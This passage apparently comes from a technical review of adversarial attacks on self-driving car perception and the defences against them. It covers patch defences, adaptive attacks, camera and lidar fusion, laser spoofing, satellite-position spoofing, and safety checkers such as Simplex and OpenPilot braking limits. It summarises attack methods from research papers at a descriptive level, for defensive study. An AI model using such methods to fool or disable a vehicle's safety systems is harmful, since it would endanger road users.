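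A less demanding goal is certified detection, which guarantees that the system notices a harmful patch, but not that it recovers the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to some images that the model misclassifies even without a patch. The car would still need a way to respond when a patch is detected.

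### Printed patches and attackers who know the defence

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences for models that detect people, using 11 detectors and 94 types of patch on 94,000 images. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 30.74 out of 100. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like normal image content, raised it to 76.53 and took about 71 milliseconds per image. PAD, which separates the patch from the scene and removes it, reached 76.12 but took about 30 seconds.

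The researchers also printed 30 types of patch and photographed them at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. Defences that worked on digital images generally worked on the photographs too, but PAD sometimes identified the person as the patch. Most defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch directly. These distances are short for driving, since a car at 45 mph covers 9 metres in less than half a second.

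The next test gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. If c is the cleaning step, an attacker who ignores it looks for the alteration that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y)

An adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step in the search and maximises

L(f(c(x + δ)), y)

The first attacker optimised the patch for a system that the car doesn't run. If a defence removes that patch, we still don't know whether another would get through. A defence tested this way can therefore look strong when published and fail soon afterwards.

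Several defences failed in this way. SAC, a model trained to find and remove patches, was easy to bypass. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so the attacker can search for a smooth patch that LGS does not alter. Jedi and Zmask held up better because they look for properties that patches need to work, so when the attacker suppressed those properties, the patch became less effective.

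PAD and DIFFender, a defence based on a diffusion model, also resisted adaptive attacks fairly well, because PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness made it hard for the attack to calculate useful gradients. Zheng and colleagues count this as relative robustness, but they also cite a 2018 paper in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that obfuscated gradients give "a false sense of security". An attacker might replace the complex step with a simpler approximation, average over many random runs, or use a search that needs no gradients.

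A defence can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it, because the patch is unfamiliar. SAC scored only 4.17 against a patch design called AdvCloak, but 71.29 after the researchers retrained it on their larger collection, which did not include AdvCloak. The same retraining improved another defence, Adyolo, only from 18.29 to 22.36, so more varied training data does not reliably solve the problem.

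Certified defences did worse than the best uncertified ones in ordinary tests. With one patch in the image, the YOLOv3 detector scored 32.20 without a defence, 69.16 with the certified defence ObjectSeeker and 87.42 with NutNet. ObjectSeeker's proof would still hold for the detections it covers even if an attacker designed a new patch of the permitted size. NutNet has no such proof, and Zheng and colleagues found it more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than DIFFender.

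### What a fair test looks like

A fair test attacks the whole defended system. For Zhang and colleagues' detector, the tester would compute gradients on the defended weights and run PGD with more steps than the training loop used. If the system includes a random step, the attack should average over it. The tester should also try an attack that does not use gradients, to check whether the defence has only made the gradients useless.

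Some simple checks can expose a faulty attack. An attack with many search steps should do at least as much harm as one with a single step, and an optimised alteration should do at least as much as random noise of the same strength. The tester should also increase the size of the allowed alteration until the detector fails. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace the whole image, so a miss rate that stays low under those conditions points to a broken test.

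The results should include the miss rate at each budget, the performance without an attack and the processing time on the car's computer. Tests on road models also need physical objects at distances where braking can still help. At 45 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 39 metres to stop, more than four times the longest distance in the printed-patch test.

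## Does checking sensors and models against one another stop attacks?

A printed jacket that hides its wearer from a camera's pedestrian detector barely affects lidar, so a car that compares the two sensors has a reason to brake. Engineers can build such cross-checks by fusing camera, lidar and radar data, combining the outputs of several models by vote, comparing an object's motion with its label, or comparing the scene with a map or with reports from other vehicles. Each check fails if an attacker can make both sides of the comparison wrong in the same way.

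### Voting and common causes

Suppose three pedestrian detectors each miss 10 percent of pedestrians, and the car accepts the majority's answer. If the misses are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models fail or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting cuts the miss rate from 10 to 2.8 percent. But low sun, for example, could affect all three models at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. If half of each model's misses have a common cause, all three miss the same 5 percent of pedestrians, and each misses another 5 percent on its own. Ignoring the small overlap, the majority's miss rate is about 5.7 percent:

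0.05 + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.057

More models would hardly help, since the common cause alone accounts for 5 of the 5.7 points.

These numbers are illustrative, and they describe ordinary driving. An attacker looks for a cause that makes all the models fail together. If the attacker finds a print that fools all three detectors, the vote will fail almost every time someone wears a jacket with that print, even if the models rarely failed together in testing. A tester therefore has to attack all the models at once to judge a voting system's security.

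The canary pattern also runs models in parallel, but it monitors differences between their predictions instead of taking a vote. Washizaki and colleagues list a version called Deployable Canary Model, in which an explainable model runs alongside the main one. A carmaker could pair its sign classifier with a simpler model that detects a red, eight-sided shape. If the main model reported a speed limit and the canary reported a stop sign, the system would record the disagreement, and engineers could examine the canary's explanation. The record could help them find altered signs, but the car would need a separate rule to react in time. Washizaki and colleagues describe the pattern in one sentence, without an example or a test, so it is at most a candidate pattern.

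A check that compares models with different tasks may be harder to evade. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing an object detector, which draws boxes, with an instance segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. If an attack removed a pedestrian's box but left the pedestrian's pixels marked, the two outputs would contradict each other. The paper justifies checking within the camera on the grounds that no other sensor can read signs, lane markings or the colour of a traffic light. However, both models process the same image, so an attacker who knows them could search for one alteration that changes both outputs consistently.

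### An object that escapes both sensors

A car that fuses a camera with a lidar has two different kinds of measurement, but it can't settle a disagreement between them by majority vote. If the car accepts an obstacle reported by either sensor, an attacker can invent an obstacle by fooling one sensor but must fool both to hide a real one. Requiring both sensors to agree makes it harder to invent obstacles, but lets an attacker hide one by fooling a single sensor. If each sensor independently misses 10 percent of obstacles, the car misses 1 percent under the first rule and 19 percent under the second.

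Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for an attack that would work under either rule. Stickers change an object's colour but not its shape, so they hardly affect lidar, whereas changing the shape affects both sensors. The researchers started with a digital traffic cone and searched for small dents and bulges that would make both the lidar model and the camera model miss it. They assumed a white-box attacker, who might buy or rent a car of the same type and reverse engineer its software.

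The researchers placed the altered objects 7 metres ahead of the car in 100 recorded street scenes and tested models from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. An attack counted as successful only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. Both models missed the altered cones and benches in every scene, and the toy cars in 91 to 97 percent of scenes. The search for shapes that would evade detection moved points on the surface by about 3 centimetres on average. Random changes of about the same size hid a cone in only 8 percent of scenes, so a test with ordinary worn cones would have made the fusion look much safer than it was.

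The evidence from physical objects is less complete. In lidar data from a real car, the model detected a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The researchers no longer had access to the car when they tested both sensors together, so they used a miniature road. There, both models missed the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19.

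In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal one in all 100. The test covered the whole driving system, but only in one scenario on a one-lane road. Cao and colleagues did not test fusion methods that use a neural network to combine sensor data.

Median smoothing reduced the attack's success rate to 66 percent, and adding altered objects to the training data reduced it to 69 percent, but neither test included an attack adapted to the defence. Adding radar would make the attack harder but might not stop it, since an object's shape also affects radar readings.

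Objects designed to fool one combination of models also fooled a different combination about 75 percent of the time. Most of the combinations shared a model, so the rate could be lower for a car with entirely different software.

### Fake points behind a real car

An attacker can also defeat fusion by interfering with only one sensor. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, studied attackers who know nothing about the car's models and use a laser to add false points to the lidar data. When the false points formed an obstacle in empty space, the camera data contradicted them, and the attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against three of the four fusion algorithms tested. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

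The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real vehicle, which exploits the fact that a single camera cannot measure distance directly. A camera maps a point that is X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead to the image position

u = cX / Z, v = cY / Z

where c is a constant of the camera. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number changes neither u nor v. A point 25 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left therefore appears in the same place as one 32 metres ahead and 1.28 metres to the left. If the false points are at 32 metres and the real car is at 25, the image seems to confirm both.

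This "frustum attack", named after the pyramid-shaped space that a box in the image covers, worked against all eight algorithms in the study, five of which used fusion. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven of them. At distances of 15 to 40 metres, they could create a false object in line with nearly every vehicle. They counted a vehicle as vulnerable if any tested combination of distance and number of points succeeded, so a single attempt would work less often. But the attacker didn't need much precision. In one example, 20 randomly scattered points made the system report a car in the wrong place, despite 238 genuine points from the car.

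Existing detectors also did poorly. CARLO checks for laser points that seem to have passed through a solid object, which suggests the object is fake. At least 99.7 percent of the successful attacks on fusion still worked with CARLO in place. An attacker could also make CARLO discard a real car as fake by adding points behind it. ShadowCatcher, which checks for an implausible shadow behind an object, stopped more attacks but rejected 64 to 97 percent of real objects when paired with the fusion algorithms. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild these detectors because the original code was unavailable, so their versions may explain part of the poor performance.

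A single false object might disappear before the car reacts, so the researchers also moved the false points over time. In one recorded scene, they added ten clusters over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In another, five clusters over one second made the vehicle ahead appear to accelerate away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up. Apollo braked for a false object when the researchers ran it on altered recordings from a simulator. On real hardware, they controlled the distance of the false points, but the laser and the victim's lidar were stationary, so the test did not show that an attacker could keep the laser aimed at a moving car.

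In a more recent attack, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) added an image of a fake object to the camera data and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The attack fooled a fusion model in 85.5 percent of cases across 400 scenes. Khan edited the data directly instead of using a projector and a laser, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to synchronise the two on a road.

Fusion can still make an attack harder. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested it on ships, including in sea trials. Their system compares camera images with other sources such as radar and the position messages that ships broadcast. In the best cases, it reduced the loss from successful patch and spoofing attacks by 100 percent and from combined perturbation attacks by 35 percent. A simpler version of the fusion accepted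 a false ship as real when false position messages coincided with radar and camera detections of a small object such as a buoy.

### Does the object move like its label?

Different kinds of objects move differently, and a sticker cannot make a pedestrian accelerate like a car. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues published in 2023, therefore detects mislabelled objects by checking whether the changes in an object's bounding box, in position and size over several frames, fit its label. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a car but the box moves like a pedestrian's, the system raises an alarm. PercepGuard cannot catch attacks that make the detector miss the pedestrian in every frame, because it then has no box to check.

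*FlyTrap* (2025) reports that PercepGuard originally detected 99 percent of attacks, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. The *FlyTrap* attack is aimed at systems that use a camera to follow a moving target, and one version is designed to keep the bounding box's movement plausible. PercepGuard detected this version only 2.8 percent of the time. The test did not involve cars, but it shows that an attacker can optimise motion as well as appearance.

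An attack can also evade the check by changing very little. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes small shifts in the boxes around other vehicles that make the self-driving car mispredict their paths. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes because the labels were correct and the motion was still plausible for a car.

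Another detector, 3D-TC2, predicts where objects should appear in the next lidar scan and looks for differences. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a 98 percent detection success rate and 91 percent recall for fake cars, at 41 scans per second. 3D-TC2 should easily find an obstacle that suddenly appears. The moving false points in Hallyburton and colleagues' experiments are a harder case, because each cluster fits the path that the earlier ones created. These points passed a statistical test of whether each new position matched the prediction, but the experiments did not test 3D-TC2.

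*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) uses a language model to make the comparison. In one case, the model receives seven frames of data in which a stop sign turns into a speed limit sign in the fourth, and it identifies the change as implausible. The first three frames are clean, however. A sign with stickers on it may fool the detector from the moment it comes into view, and the car would then have a consistent history of wrong labels.

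The car's own movement can also make false position estimates look consistent over time. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on an object looks different as the car's viewing angle changes, which shifts the object's estimated position smoothly from frame to frame. The car then perceives movement that isn't there and brakes unnecessarily. The paper concludes that sensor fusion and checks over time reduce this weakness but do not eliminate it, though its experiments covered only a few models and driving systems.

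### The car's own position

A self-driving car can misjudge its own position as well as its surroundings. Many self-driving systems estimate position by combining satellite signals, lidar scans matched to a map, and motion sensors. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested whether false satellite signals could cause errors in one such system, Apollo's, which uses a Kalman filter to weight each reading by its certainty.

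In one dimension, let q be the predicted position, P the variance of that prediction, z a new reading and R the variance of the reading. The filter calculates

new position = q + K(z − q), with K = P / (P + R)

and treats the reading as an outlier if

(z − q)² / (P + R) > 3.841

In an example with invented numbers, satellite readings have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, so R is 25 square centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation is 2 centimetres, P is 4 square centimetres, and the largest false offset that passes the test is 10.5 centimetres. K is 0.14, so that offset moves the estimate by only 1.5 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation rises to 10 centimetres, P is 100 square centimetres. The filter then accepts an offset of up to 21.9 centimetres, which moves the estimate by up to 17.5 centimetres.

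The correct lidar reading is now 17.5 centimetres from the estimate. The false reading has also reduced the filter's uncertainty, P, from 100 to 20. If the lidar has the same variance as the satellite readings, its test value is 17.5² / (20 + 25) = 6.8, which is above the limit, so the filter rejects the correct sensor and continues to follow the false one. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect and found that it can make the error grow exponentially.

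Fusion limited the damage most of the time, but an attacker can still succeed by following the car and waiting for the filter to become uncertain. Even with the most effective false signals the researchers could find, 71 percent of attacks on a real driving recording moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres. Forcing the car off the road requires an error of more than 90 centimetres, and forcing it into the opposite lane requires 2.4 metres. When the attacker waited for the filter to become uncertain, two-minute attacks with the best settings reached the off-road error at least 97 percent of the time and the opposite-lane error at least 91.3 percent of the time on each of six recordings. When the attacker had to find suitable settings beforehand, the rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent.

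One answer is to compare the estimated position with the lane markings. Shen (2022), in *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, presents a defence called LD3. A camera measures how far the car is from the lane lines, and LD3 compares this with the distance implied by the fused position. The thesis monitors the difference with a cumulative sum, which can reveal a small error that persists. In its basic form, it is

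Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |dₜ| − b)

where dₜ is the difference at time t and b is the amount of error that the system tolerates. If b is 10 centimetres and the alarm threshold is 50, a steady error of 5 centimetres never triggers an alarm, while one of 25 does so on the fourth reading. An attacker could keep the error at 10 centimetres indefinitely without being noticed, but would still be far from the 90 centimetres needed to leave the road.

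*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), the paper on LD3, tests it against two adaptive attacks. One was an idealised attack that tried to stay below the alarm threshold, and the other targeted lane detection while the car was responding to an alarm. LD3 withstood both. It also ran on two open-source driving systems, in simulation and on a physical vehicle, and stopped the vehicle in its lane. This evidence is stronger than that for most cross-checks, but LD3 covers only sideways errors and needs visible lane markings. The thesis includes a test on a night-time recording.

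### Maps, other sensors and other vehicles

A stored map can expose some errors in perception. If the map shows a stop sign at an intersection but the detector reports a speed limit sign, the mismatch is a reason for the car to slow down. Stickers on a sign cannot change the map, but the map may be out of date, and it does not show where pedestrians are.

A map check also depends on the car's position. Shen's thesis describes an attack that uses false position data to make a car look for a traffic light in the wrong part of the image. In one example, the car mistakes the green light at the next intersection for its own. The map and camera both work correctly, but the false position is a common cause of failure.

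Redundant sensors can help identify which sensor is under attack. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022) describes a system that uses data from three sensors to produce two depth maps of the same scene and raises an alarm if they differ too much. With one lidar and three cameras, the system can run this comparison on several groups of sensors. In the table below, the letters A to D stand for the four sensors.

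| Sensor under attack | Group A, B, D | Group A, C, D | Group B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Match | Match | Match |
| A | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| B | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |
| C | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| D | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |

Zhang proves that a system with one lidar and n cameras can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors. With three cameras, the limit is one. If an attacker interferes with two of the three cameras, all three groups of sensors being compared can show a mismatch, which looks the same as an attack on the lidar. The car might then discard the working lidar and trust the two compromised cameras.

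The attacks in Zhang's experiments added false signals to part of the lidar data or a round spot of light to a camera image. Comparing depth measurements is suited to detecting these attacks because they disturb the measurements. It would not expose Cao and colleagues' cone, because the cone is where the sensors place it. All the depth measurements could agree while both detection models failed to recognise the cone as an obstacle.

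Zhang also proposes comparing lidar scans from neighbouring cars, which view the scene from different positions. To save bandwidth, each car sends only the regions where objects are likely to be. Since each scan shows only part of an object, the system fills in the rest with a mirror image before comparing the scans. Zhang describes the experiments as preliminary and the accuracy as "fair".

Jakobsen, Knudsen and Andersen, in *Analysis of Sensor Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this approach works only when other vehicles are nearby, and that one of them could send false data. With only two cars, the receiver cannot tell which is wrong. A third might help, unless one attacker controls two of the three.

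### What is hard for one attacker to fake?

Comparing models that process the same image offers the least protection, because an attacker can search for one alteration that fools them all. Using different sensors protects against attacks that affect only colour or only laser pulses, but an object with the right shape can affect every sensor pointed at it. Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras and lidars at very different positions, since a shape that escapes detection from one angle may be detected from another, but they leave this to future work.

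An independent measurement of distance would remove the weakness that the frustum attack exploits. Radar measures distance directly, so a false lidar object at 32 metres should not have a matching radar signal when the only real car is at 25 metres. To evade this check, the attacker would need a second device that produced a false radar signal at the same distance and time, which would be harder than using one laser but not impossible.

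LD3 makes the attacker's task harder in another way, because satellite signals and lane markings have no common source and tampering with one does not change the other. An attacker would have to interfere with both and keep the errors consistent as the car moves. Of the checks described here, LD3 has the best evidence of resisting adaptive attacks, though only for one kind of error.

The best comparison therefore depends on what the attacker can alter. For the woman in the printed jacket, lidar is a good choice because the print changes her appearance but not her shape. For a permanent stop sign, the car can use a map if it checks its position independently. A temporary stop sign at roadworks is harder to check because only the camera can read it and the map may not include it. An attacker may then have to fool only the camera.

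## How can the vehicle stay safe when a model has been fooled?

When no second source can expose a model's error, the car needs to limit the harm that error can do. Containment patterns do this by placing something simpler than the model between its output and the brakes, throttle and steering.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a common arrangement with a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer, the complex driving software, proposes a path or a speed. The checker receives the proposal, the car's state and the tracks of nearby objects, and either allows the proposal or intervenes. The fallback is the simpler behaviour that follows an intervention, such as a controlled stop.

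### A veto over the planner

Judging a path is easier than finding one, so the checker can be much simpler than the planner. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a rule-based planner with a learned one and uses a single checker for both. The checker predicts where other road users will be by assuming they keep their current speed and direction. If a proposed path fails the check, the system tries the next-best proposal, so the vehicle doesn't always have to stop.

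Each planner originally had its own check, which braked at 4.05 metres per second squared if it predicted an at-fault collision within two seconds. The check applied only below 5 metres per second, or 11 mph. *Mosaic* removes the speed condition and brakes harder. But at the original braking rate, a two-second warning is enough to stop for a stationary obstacle only at speeds up to 16.2 metres per second, about 36 mph.

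### Handing over while there is still room to stop

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture pairs an unverifiable high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. A decision module switches to the verified controller while that controller can still keep the car safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

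For a controller that only brakes, and an obstacle that doesn't move, the rule follows from the stopping distance. The car is in the safe region as long as

v·L + v² / (2a) ≤ d

where v is the speed, L the delay before braking starts, a the deceleration and d the distance to the obstacle. At 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a delay of 0.048 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 15.7 metres. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car covers another 1.5 metres between checks. The module therefore has to switch when the distance is still at least 17.2 metres, or earlier if the planner might accelerate in the meantime.

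The same formula gives rule-based limits. A speed limit can keep the car slow enough to stop within the distance at which it can reliably detect an obstacle. For following another car, the rule can allow for the distance that car would cover while braking:

gap ≥ v·L + v² / (2a) − u² / (2b)

Here u is the speed of the car ahead and b is its hardest braking. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the delay is half a second, and the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the front car at 8, then the gap must be at least 18.3 metres. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues for the idea of a safety envelope around the car.

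A cautious estimate of braking makes the safe region smaller and interventions more frequent. If engineers assume a wet road and halve the deceleration, the car in the first example needs 30.7 metres to stop instead of 15.7. Using that figure on dry days would trigger many needless handovers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots that follow a path. Its system chooses among several verified controllers and calculates the safe region for the current conditions as the robot moves. The system remained safe under injected faults and contained the errors of a controller trained to imitate example behaviour.

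### An attacked detector misses a stopped car

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stopped car at 15 metres per second, and an attack has made its neural network miss the obstacle. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, designed a checker for such misses. It runs next to the main driving software, in their case Baidu's Apollo, and proceeds as follows:

1. The neural network produces its list of objects, without the stopped car.
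2. The checker takes the raw lidar points and calculates the slope between neighbouring ones. Points on the road lie almost flat, while points on the back of a car rise steeply. A slope of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle.
3. The checker compares its obstacles with the network's list and finds one that the list doesn't cover.
4. It works out whether the obstacle could be in the car's path within the time the car needs to stop.
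5. Since it could, the checker overrides the planner and brakes.

The second step uses geometry rather than a learned model, so engineers can calculate when it will work. Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so a more distant obstacle must be taller to guarantee detection. Bansal and colleagues assume the back of a saloon car is 0.75 metres high and calculate a maximum safe speed of 17.71 metres per second (about 40 mph) for an obstacle of that height. Working backwards from that speed with the stopping formula gives a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres.

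At 15 metres per second, the car would stop with about 5 metres to spare. If the lidar scans ten times a second, waiting for the next scan could use up 1.5 metres of that margin. At 45 mph, the car would need 28 metres to stop. If it detected the stopped car ahead at 21 metres, it would hit it at about 23 mph, with a quarter of its original kinetic energy.

The delay of 0.048 seconds used here is the sum of the longest computing times the researchers measured for the checker's parts. Their own calculation of the safe speed assumes only 0.01 seconds. Using the longer delay lowers the safe speed by less than 0.3 metres per second, but the difference shows that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers engineers put into it.

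Bansal and colleagues tested the obstacle detection on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, containing 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers checked these by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other ten to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two boxes. In 2,400 simulations of the whole driving system, a car travelling below the safe speed did as well when an obstacle was missed as when it braked from the first moment.

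The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a pedestrian stepping into the road. The checker also drops its override as soon as the main software reports the obstacle. An attack could therefore pass the check if it left the stopped car among the reported obstacles but made the planner predict that the car would drive off.

Because the checker doesn't have to recognise what an obstacle is, it might brake for the specially shaped cones that fooled both camera and lidar models in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has reported testing this, and the checker would be certain to detect a low cone only at short range. An attacker who removed the obstacle's points from the lidar data would defeat both the network and the checker.

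### When the checker reads the same false data

Now suppose the checker takes its distances from the attacked model. Many emergency braking systems calculate the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In one design based on published braking guidelines, the system starts braking when

gap / closing speed < v / 3.8

with v in metres per second. A car at 40 mph is catching up with one at 30 mph, so the gap closes at 4.5 metres per second. The threshold is 4.7 seconds, and with correct data the system would brake at a gap of 21 metres.

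An attacker has put a patch on the car ahead that makes the model overestimate the gap. The error is 10 metres when the true gap is 25 metres or more, 15 metres when it is between 20 and 25 metres, and 38 metres when it is below 20 metres. The reported gap never falls below 35 metres, and the calculated time to collision stays above 7.8 seconds. If neither car changes speed, they crash without the emergency brake activating, even though its formula, software and brakes all work correctly. Checks on following distance or on a planned path fail in the same way when their input comes from the attacked model.

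Such a dependence can easily return, as a newer version of the lidar checker shows. The original ignores lanes, so it brakes for some obstacles that the car would pass safely. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) therefore give the checker the lane markings found by the learned model. The new checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

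In simulation, the learned driver on its own hit an undetected obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, while both versions of the checker prevented every collision. With a harmless obstacle in the next lane, the old version finished one of ten routes because it kept braking to a stop, and the new version finished seven.

The improvement gives an attacker a new target, lane detection. Someone who shifted the detected lane markings could make the stopped car appear to be in the next lane, and the checker would only release the throttle. The researchers argue, correctly, that the mathematical guarantee is unchanged because it never covered errors in lane detection, but the old version would have braked. They treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But one model produces both outputs from the same sensor data, so a single attack might corrupt both.

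### What prevented accidents in OpenPilot

The 2025 study behind the braking formula and the patch above compared several interventions in one system. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator. The car drove at 50 mph and approached slower traffic in six scenarios:

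- The car ahead keeps a steady 30 mph.
- It accelerates from 30 to 40 mph.
- It slows from 40 to 30 mph.
- It brakes suddenly to a stop.
- Another car cuts in from the next lane.
- The nearer of two cars ahead changes lane and reveals the one in front of it.

One attack falsified the distance to the car ahead. Another bent the steering path by 3 percent, as a patch on the road might, and a third did both. The researchers ran each attack 120 times per set of interventions, with 20 runs in each scenario. Without intervention, the car crashed or left its lane in every run. The table shows the share of accidents that each intervention prevented.

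| Intervention | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking on attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits and braking on attacked data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, command limits and braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
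| A second learned controller | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

Under the distance attack, emergency braking prevented all 120 accidents when it had its own sensor, but only 23 when it used the attacked data. The simulation assumed that the independent sensor was always right, so preventing all 120 is a best case. Some cars give emergency braking a separate sensor, but others run it on the same model as the driver assistance, and a few switch it off while the assistance is active.

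Steering attacks were harder to stop. Emergency braking helped in some runs by halting the car before it left the lane. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, which is long compared with the time a car takes to drift across a lane line. The driver prevented 77.5 percent of these accidents with a one-second reaction time, but only 40 percent with 3.5 seconds. The second learned controller received correct data and avoided nearly all collisions under the distance attack, but it left the lane in two-thirds of those runs.

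The interventions also interfered with each other. Under the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2 percent of accidents, more than any combination of interventions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which had the highest priority and could override the driver. However, adding only the command limits cut the rate to 38.3 percent, and adding emergency braking as well raised it back to 50 percent or more. This suggests that the limits may have interfered with the driver's corrections, although they had the lowest priority. The study didn't test the limits on their own, so their separate effect is unknown.

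The percentages don't include the chance that a printed patch fails, because the researchers inserted the errors directly into the model's outputs, at sizes reported in earlier attacks. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 attack-free runs, ten of them in the scenario with the sudden stop, so some of the prevented accidents would have happened even without an attack.

### Least privilege for the AI component

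The command limits in this study are an example of least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the access it needs for its task. OpenPilot reaches the car's internal network through a separate device. That device's firmware blocks any command to accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared or brake at more than 3.5, so an attacker who controls the driving software still can't command full throttle.

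Limiting braking to 3.5 metres per second squared means a car needs about 58 metres to stop from 45 mph, compared with 27 metres at 7.5. Emergency braking therefore needs a separate route to the brakes that the driving software cannot use. Fixed limits also do not adapt to the situation, so they permit gentle acceleration even if a stopped car is 20 metres ahead.

The principle also applies to the other learned parts. A pedestrian detector needs only to read camera images and write a list of objects, so a firewall can reject any brake command from the detector's computer. The detector also shouldn't be able to change the checker's settings or software.

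*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) suggests protecting each message according to how much it affects the car's movement. Engineers could save computing time by leaving some messages unauthenticated if they can show that falsifying them would shift the car's path only slightly. An attacker who falsified these messages could then make the ride worse but not unsafe.

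Two channels that look separate on a diagram can still share parts. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex arrangement doesn't by itself establish independence. Engineers must also examine what the channels share, including sensors, power, processors, memory and communication. For example, if the checker runs on the same processor as the detector, an attacker who overloads that processor could delay the checker until it is too late to brake.

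### Monitors as triggers

A runtime monitor can also check the model itself and start the fallback when the model seems unreliable. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of such monitors, treats choosing a recovery action as part of the design, along with the detection method and the safety requirements. The car might slow down, take a cautious route or ask the driver to take over.

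The model's own confidence is as weak a trigger here as in the rule-based safeguard described earlier. Better uncertainty estimates took a lot of computation. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a method that ran a steering model 128 times for each estimate. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) used uncertainty to adjust OpenPilot's planning and control, and reduced the sideways deviation caused by a road patch by 55 to 90 percent in simulation. However, the 2025 results show that steering attacks can still cause accidents despite several other safeguards.

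More recent monitors still miss many unsafe plans. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compared monitors on 100 plans from a driving model, nine of which were unsafe. The existing safety monitors it used as baselines each flagged between zero and four of the nine. On another set of 15 unsafe plans, a rule-based monitor and one that measures the time gap to other vehicles each flagged four. The samples are small, and the plans didn't come from adaptive attacks.

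A monitor can also fail. *HALO* (2025), a safety architecture for a self-driving racing car, checks whether software components are running, whether their data are sound and whether the car is behaving safely. It assumes that all its monitors work correctly. A designer could make each monitor send a regular signal and make the car stop if a signal is missing. That would expose a broken monitor, but it would also let an attacker stop the car by blocking the signal.

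### What false alarms cost

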